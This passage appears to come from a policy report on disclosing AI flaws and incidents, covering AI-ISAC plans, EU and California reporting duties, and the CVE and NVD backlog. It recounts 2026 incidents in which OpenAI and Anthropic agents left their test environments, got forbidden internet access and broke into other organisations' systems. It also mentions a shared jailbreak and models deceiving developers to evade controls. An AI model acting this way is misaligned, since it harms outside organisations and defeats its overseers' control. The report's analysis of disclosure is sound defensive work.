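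A filter is faster, but it screens the model's inputs or outputs and leaves the model unchanged, so it protects only while it is running. Anthropic, for example, says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins its models committed during testing in 2026, but the tests ran without those safeguards.

The developer can also withdraw a model. After its own incident that July, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved. Withdrawal is the most reliable of these remedies, but also the most disruptive if customers depend on the model.

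When a developer changes a hosted model on its own servers, every user gets the change at once, whereas traditional software patches can sit uninstalled for years. The developer still needs to know which version to change, because several may be in use at the same time through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version, the access route and the user's location, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

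None of this works for a model whose weights the developer has released. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them, remove the filters, or build new models that inherit the flaw. The developer can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it can't recall the old one.

The case for a fixed disclosure deadline is weaker when a model's weights have been released. CERT/CC gives a supplier 45 days to prepare a patch, then publishes the vulnerability so that users know to install it. With released weights, many copies will remain vulnerable to the same jailbreak prompt however long the coordinator waits. A coordinator might do better to warn the companies that run the model and describe the general technique, while withholding the exact prompts.

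### The planned AI-ISAC

Companies that run AI systems also need warnings about attacks on their peers. In other industries, many of these warnings come through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), whose members exchange information about threats. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would create it with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

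In February 2026 the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said several options remained open and he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to get the design right so industry wouldn't later form "a separate, parallel group".

Other groups have appeared since. In July 2026 the White House announced one that would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*). In August an industry alliance that includes NVIDIA announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The exchange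 looks rather like the parallel group Andersen had hoped to prevent. In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA had no visible part in it, and experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

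*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC's response to the Action Plan, argues for using the ISACs that already exist. IT-ISAC is the information technology industry's own center and, like the other existing centers, has an interest in the answer. Using existing centers makes sense for attacks on their members. If thieves attack a hospital through an AI tool, the hospital can tell the health-sector center, which already has staff and confidentiality rules. Existing centers are less suited to the fiction jailbreak, which concerns hospitals, banks and the four developers at once. The developers need a common forum for that, though it could be a group inside an existing center.

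Whoever runs the center, companies will ask whether sharing can get them into legal trouble. A warning to competitors might look like collusion, and an admission of a flaw could turn up in a lawsuit or a regulator's file. US protections against this have become less reliable:

- In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismantled the council under which companies had discussed threats with the government. That September Congress let the law that protected information sharing lapse, as FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from a Washington think tank, recounts.
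- Congress revived the law only temporarily. It was close to expiring again in November 2026, when the White House task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters).
- The department replaced its old council after 15 months but left out the liability protections that industry had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

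*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. A company might use any such protection to escape blame for a flaw in its product. A narrow law could protect companies for sharing information but leave them liable for any harm their products caused.

### Voluntary reports and legal duties

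CERT/CC developed around voluntary, confidential reports. CISA took the same approach in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025, which explains how AI companies and their customers can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities. The weakness of this approach is that companies can choose not to report.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 take away that choice for serious cases.

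| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028, since a 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules |
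| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |

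The EU Act and SB 53 set high thresholds for harm. A "serious incident" under the EU Act involves death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The fiction jailbreak would not meet either law's threshold until someone used it to do serious damage.

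A law that requires incident reports can still keep them confidential, as SB 53 does by exempting them from California's public-records law. But other developers won't learn from a confidential report to a state office that they should check their own models. FLARE-AI doesn't solve this problem, since it doesn't format reports for regulators.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued for combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from members of the public. This combination suits AI well because a legal duty captures the grave cases that a company would be most tempted to hide, while voluntary reports can bring in flaws and near misses that fall below any sensible legal threshold. Members of the public who have been harmed may also know about it before the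 developer does. But a company may volunteer less if the same report could start an investigation, so the voluntary channel needs some separation from the enforcer.

### The 2026 agent incidents

Two disclosures in July 2026 tested these arrangements. During evaluations of their hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

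On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI staff began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July and linked their own models to the break-in on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models had also exploited an unknown vulnerability in another company's software. Although AI had found it, this was an ordinary software flaw, and OpenAI reported it to the supplier in the usual way (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also promised to notify the owners of other services where its models had used exposed credentials.

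OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates. The review of 141,006 test runs started on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents. On 27 July Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and began contacting the three affected organisations. It reached only two at first, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic announced the incidents publicly on 30 July. In September it disclosed a fourth case, as Muncaster reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

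The companies told the victims within days of learning what had happened, but they took much longer to find out. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen agents getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp its significance. An outside reporting body can't fix this delay, and neither can a legal deadline that starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident.

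Public announcements were the main way others were warned. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review within two days. Thailand's national response team passed on the news ten days after the first announcement, in ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor added its entry later still, in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which carries an AI-generated summary. Neither OpenAI's first notice nor Anthropic's lists a CERT or a regulator among the recipients, though either company may have told one privately.

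A coordinator could have helped most between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but apparently not whose agent it was, and OpenAI discovered the link only after its own alert. A team with contacts at every major AI developer, like CERT/CC's original network of experts, could have called each company on 16 July and asked it to check its logs.

The legal reporting duties don't clearly cover these cases. Neither company reported any deaths or injuries, so most of SB 53's categories don't apply. OpenAI's models got around their controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company or raised catastrophic risk enough to trigger the remaining category. In Europe, the code of practice asks for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing entirely outside the law,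 according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). The European Commission may soon have to take a position, because it planned to open formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters on 4 December.

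## What do CVE's funding and workload problems imply for an AI registry?

In April 2025 the CVE Program nearly lost its only funder. In 2026 it published more than twice as many records as in any earlier year, and the NVD, which adds details to those records, fell far behind. An AI registry, meaning a public list of AI flaws or incidents, could run into the same problems.

The surge is in flaws in ordinary software, and AI tools found many of them. Few CVEs are for flaws in AI systems. The security research group Cisco Talos counted 330 AI-related CVEs in 2025, less than 1% of that year's total.

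### The 2025 funding crisis

MITRE runs CVE under a contract with the US government, which has always been the program's sole funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In April 2025 the contract nearly ran out. If it had, the old records would have stayed available on the code-hosting site GitHub, but MITRE would have added no new ones, CPO Magazine (2025) reported. CISA extended the contract at the last minute by 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* (2025).

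After the scare, members of the CVE Board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, that could take over the list, as Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025) recounts. The EU also has a vulnerability database, but it isn't an independent replacement because it relies on CVE identifiers. CISA argued against moving the program to a private body, saying that private entities have conflicts of interest and put shareholders ahead of national security. The objection about shareholders doesn't apply to a non-profit, but a non-profit might still have a conflict of interest if it depended on donations from the companies whose flaws it lists.

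CISA is still the CVE program's only funder. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, the CISA official responsible for the program, said that its money was secure and that "funding has never been an issue" (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). CVE had received a protected budget line that January, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the vulnerability-disclosure project disclose.io. Some members of Congress want a firmer guarantee, and *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill. By August officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

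An AI registry would be safer if it didn't depend on one agency's contract, though one funder did sustain CVE for more than 25 years. The large AI developers could afford to fund a registry, but they have the most to lose from an unflattering record. Several governments could share the cost, as the Institute for Security and Technology wants for CVE, but they would have to agree on how to run the registry.

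A cheaper precaution is to let anyone copy the records and to decide in advance who will issue identifiers if the registry closes. A law could also guarantee the registry's funding, but it should let the registry define an AI flaw, because nobody has settled on a definition yet and Congress would be slow to revise one.

### More than 100,000 records in a year

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI trends, counts CVE records by publication date. Its monthly figures give these totals:

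| Year | CVE records published | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% |

Other counts differ slightly, partly because MITRE and the CNAs publish some records late and reject others. Infosecurity Magazine, for example, gives 48,171 for 2025.

Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, put the year's total at more than 67,000 CVE records by 18 September. Two months later Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported that the total had passed 100,000. Epoch AI's count supports both figures. If records arrived evenly within each month, its count passed 67,000 around 20 September and 100,000 around 20 November. By then about 17,000 new records were appearing each month, more than four times the 2025 average. In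 February FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had predicted only 50,000 for the whole year, and even the forecast of 96,000 that Mascellino cited in September was too low.

AI-assisted discovery is the most likely main cause. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own, and gave selected partners access so they could secure their software. OpenAI launched a similar scheme in May. To avoid noise from less reliable reporters, Epoch AI (2026) looked only at 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. In July these organisations published around 2,500 CVEs of high or critical severity, about five times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement.

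AI doesn't explain all of the growth. Epoch AI notes that more people may also have looked for bugs. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) points to GitHub's campaign to add older advisories and to the output of VulnCheck, a security company. More organisations can now issue identifiers too. *Software vulnerabilities published per month* (Poleg, 2026) therefore warns that CVE totals measure how much people report, not how insecure software is.

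Fixes haven't kept pace with discoveries. By 22 May Anthropic had formally reported 530 serious bugs to the maintainers of the affected software, who had patched 75, according to *Policy Pulse*. Some of those reports were only weeks old, which partly explains the low number of patches, but maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down.

### How the NVD fell behind

Security staff have relied on the NVD for severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST's analysts added these details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to The Hacker News (2026). Even so, the backlog grew from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*.

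In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE. It now prioritises the flaws it thinks pose the most systemic risk. It moved the backlog from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, although users can ask for a particular record by email. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying of the growing volume that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

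Management was a problem as well as volume. The backlog had doubled before Mythos existed, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST had not managed the database well enough to clear the backlog or keep up with new submissions. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats were outpacing traditional methods, and proposed structural changes to the whole CVE system.

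CVE kept issuing identifiers while the NVD stalled, because different organisations did the two jobs. An AI registry could copy this separation by giving each report an identifier before anyone judges its severity, and by clearly marking unreviewed records. Unreviewed records are riskier for incidents than for vulnerabilities, because they might falsely accuse a named company of hurting someone.

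An AI registry could also be overwhelmed sooner than CVE was. A script can quickly write 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and a reviewer may have to run each one repeatedly because the model fails only sometimes. Software can do much of that checking, but a complaint that a hiring tool is unfair has to be assessed by a person with access to the data and a view of what fairness requires. The registry would need enough staff for such complaints, even if most of its reports were jailbreaks.

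### What officials and the CVE Program did about the surge

The CVE Program (2026) held a virtual forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July to find out where the pressure was worst, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before. Many reports were duplicates, and others looked professional but were wrong. One speaker described reports that cited files and functions missing from the software. Participants named triage, sorting real problems from false ones, as the main bottleneck, and many mentioned burnout. People with heavy workloads were probably more likely to attend, so the forum isn't a fair sample of the industry.

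Jerry Gamblin, the forecaster, told the forum not to panic, arguing that CVE is a naming system and that only a small fraction of the flaws it names need urgent action. Figures from Zero Day Clock (2026), a public scoreboard, support him. It counted 57,883 new CVEs in the first eight months of the year, while catalogues of vulnerabilities known to be under attack added only 674. But his argument is more reassuring for a company deciding what to patch than for a volunteer maintainer, who has to read every report to find the few that matter.

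The program is also running a trial that lets frontier AI companies act as CNAs for flaws they find in other organisations' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* says these companies may find flaws faster than the existing process can handle. The trial will initially last six months. A participating company must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, check for duplicates and propose a fix where feasible. It can assign an identifier and publish the record only if the supplier isn't itself a CNA, 72 hours have passed since the company made contact, and no other CNA has done so.

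The pilot sensibly puts much of the checking on the companies that produce the findings. It is less clear whether 72 hours is long enough for a volunteer maintainer. At its 19 August meeting, the board asked a small group to look again at scope, duplicates and who gets credit, according to the CVE Program.

CISA responded in September by publishing a "Quality Era" framework. The agency argues that faster discovery helps only if the resulting records are complete, consistent and timely. The framework covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records, and suggests metrics such as how often records need correcting after publication. It sets no targets or deadlines. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that CISA could already publish many of these metrics (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

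Meanwhile, a White House executive order of 2 June had required the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with CISA and the National Security Agency. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) lists the clearinghouse's three tasks: to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities so that efforts don't conflict, to find and validate vulnerabilities, and to prioritise fixes and distribute patches. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* objected that the order doesn't specify how flaws found by AI models should be disclosed to defenders. disclose.io works on disclosure standards, so it has an interest in the point, but without a specified disclosure process the clearinghouse could compete with coordinators such as CERT/CC.

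All these measures deal with software flaws that AI has found. They would help if an AI model discovered a bug in a small open-source library, but they don't provide a way to report a jailbreak of the model itself.

### Records too thin to act on

Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that he supported everything in CISA's plan. But he complained that it did nothing about what he considers CVE's biggest problem: a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Without one, a company's tools can't reliably match a new record to the company's installed software, so a person has to do it, which is unworkable at 17,000 records a month.

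CVE's founders deliberately kept its records minimal. This design works only if someone else reliably adds the details, and the NVD no longer does so for every CVE.

The equivalent detail for AI is the exact model version and how the user reached it. An AI registry could refuse any report without this information, but it would lose good reports, because someone using a hosted chatbot often can't tell which version answered. It would be better to accept the report and have the developer fill in the version, though the registry would then depend on the developer's cooperation.

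### Suppliers who record their own flaws

Software companies that act as CNAs know their own products best, but they also have a reason to keep the number of recorded flaws low. NIST no longer adds its own severity score when a CNA has supplied one, according to SecurityWeek, so a supplier's rating of its own flaw can be the only one in the NVD. The loss of NIST's scores may not matter much, though. *Policy Pulse* reports the inspector general's finding that they matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time.

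Some records also bundle several flaws under one identifier, which makes the flaws harder to track and lowers the count. Bundling may be meant to save work rather than to hide anything. According to the CVE Program, its board decided on 2 September to prepare a change that would make one identifier per vulnerability a firm requirement, and to develop penalties that could end in removal from the program.

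The public data doesn't show that suppliers generally hide flaws. Linux did the opposite, assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes after it became a CNA in February 2024. But the data wouldn't include flaws that a supplier fixed without recording them.

An AI developer therefore shouldn't have the final say on whether a flaw in its own model enters a registry. The case for this is stronger than in software, because outsiders can't inspect the weights of a hosted model and the developer can argue that a jailbreak isn't a flaw. The registry could adapt the pilot's 72-hour rule and let another organisation assign an identifier if the developer hasn't done so by a deadline. It could also publish the developer's objections alongside the record, as CERT/CC does in disputes. The registry would have to accept that some developers might share less information as a result.

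### Could AI developers share the work as CNAs do?

The best reply to these worries is that CVE's design worked. It had 502 CNAs by the end of March 2026, and the list held about 327,000 records by mid-April. Spreading the work so widely allowed the program to more than double its output in a year. The program also continued through the funding crisis without a gap, but this is weaker evidence than its growth because it depended on a last-minute decision by one agency.

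Delegation also limits any one supplier's control. Some of the busiest CNAs write none of the software they assign identifiers for. The Stack reported that the largest CNA in 2025 was Patchstack, a WordPress plugin security company, which assigned 7,007 identifiers.

A few companies build the leading AI models, so delegating to developers wouldn't work the way it does for CVE. If each company recorded the flaws in its own models, they would control nearly all of the registry's entries on the most widely used systems. They would also struggle to record a flaw that their models share, such as the fiction jailbreak, because each company would see it only in its own models.

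The many companies that build products on these models can join CVE as numbering authorities (CNAs) and assign CVE IDs to ordinary vulnerabilities. For flaws in the models' behaviour, a registry could delegate to outsiders such as university groups, security companies, government testing institutes and CERT/CC. They would need access to the models and a common rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw, since otherwise each organisation could count flaws differently.
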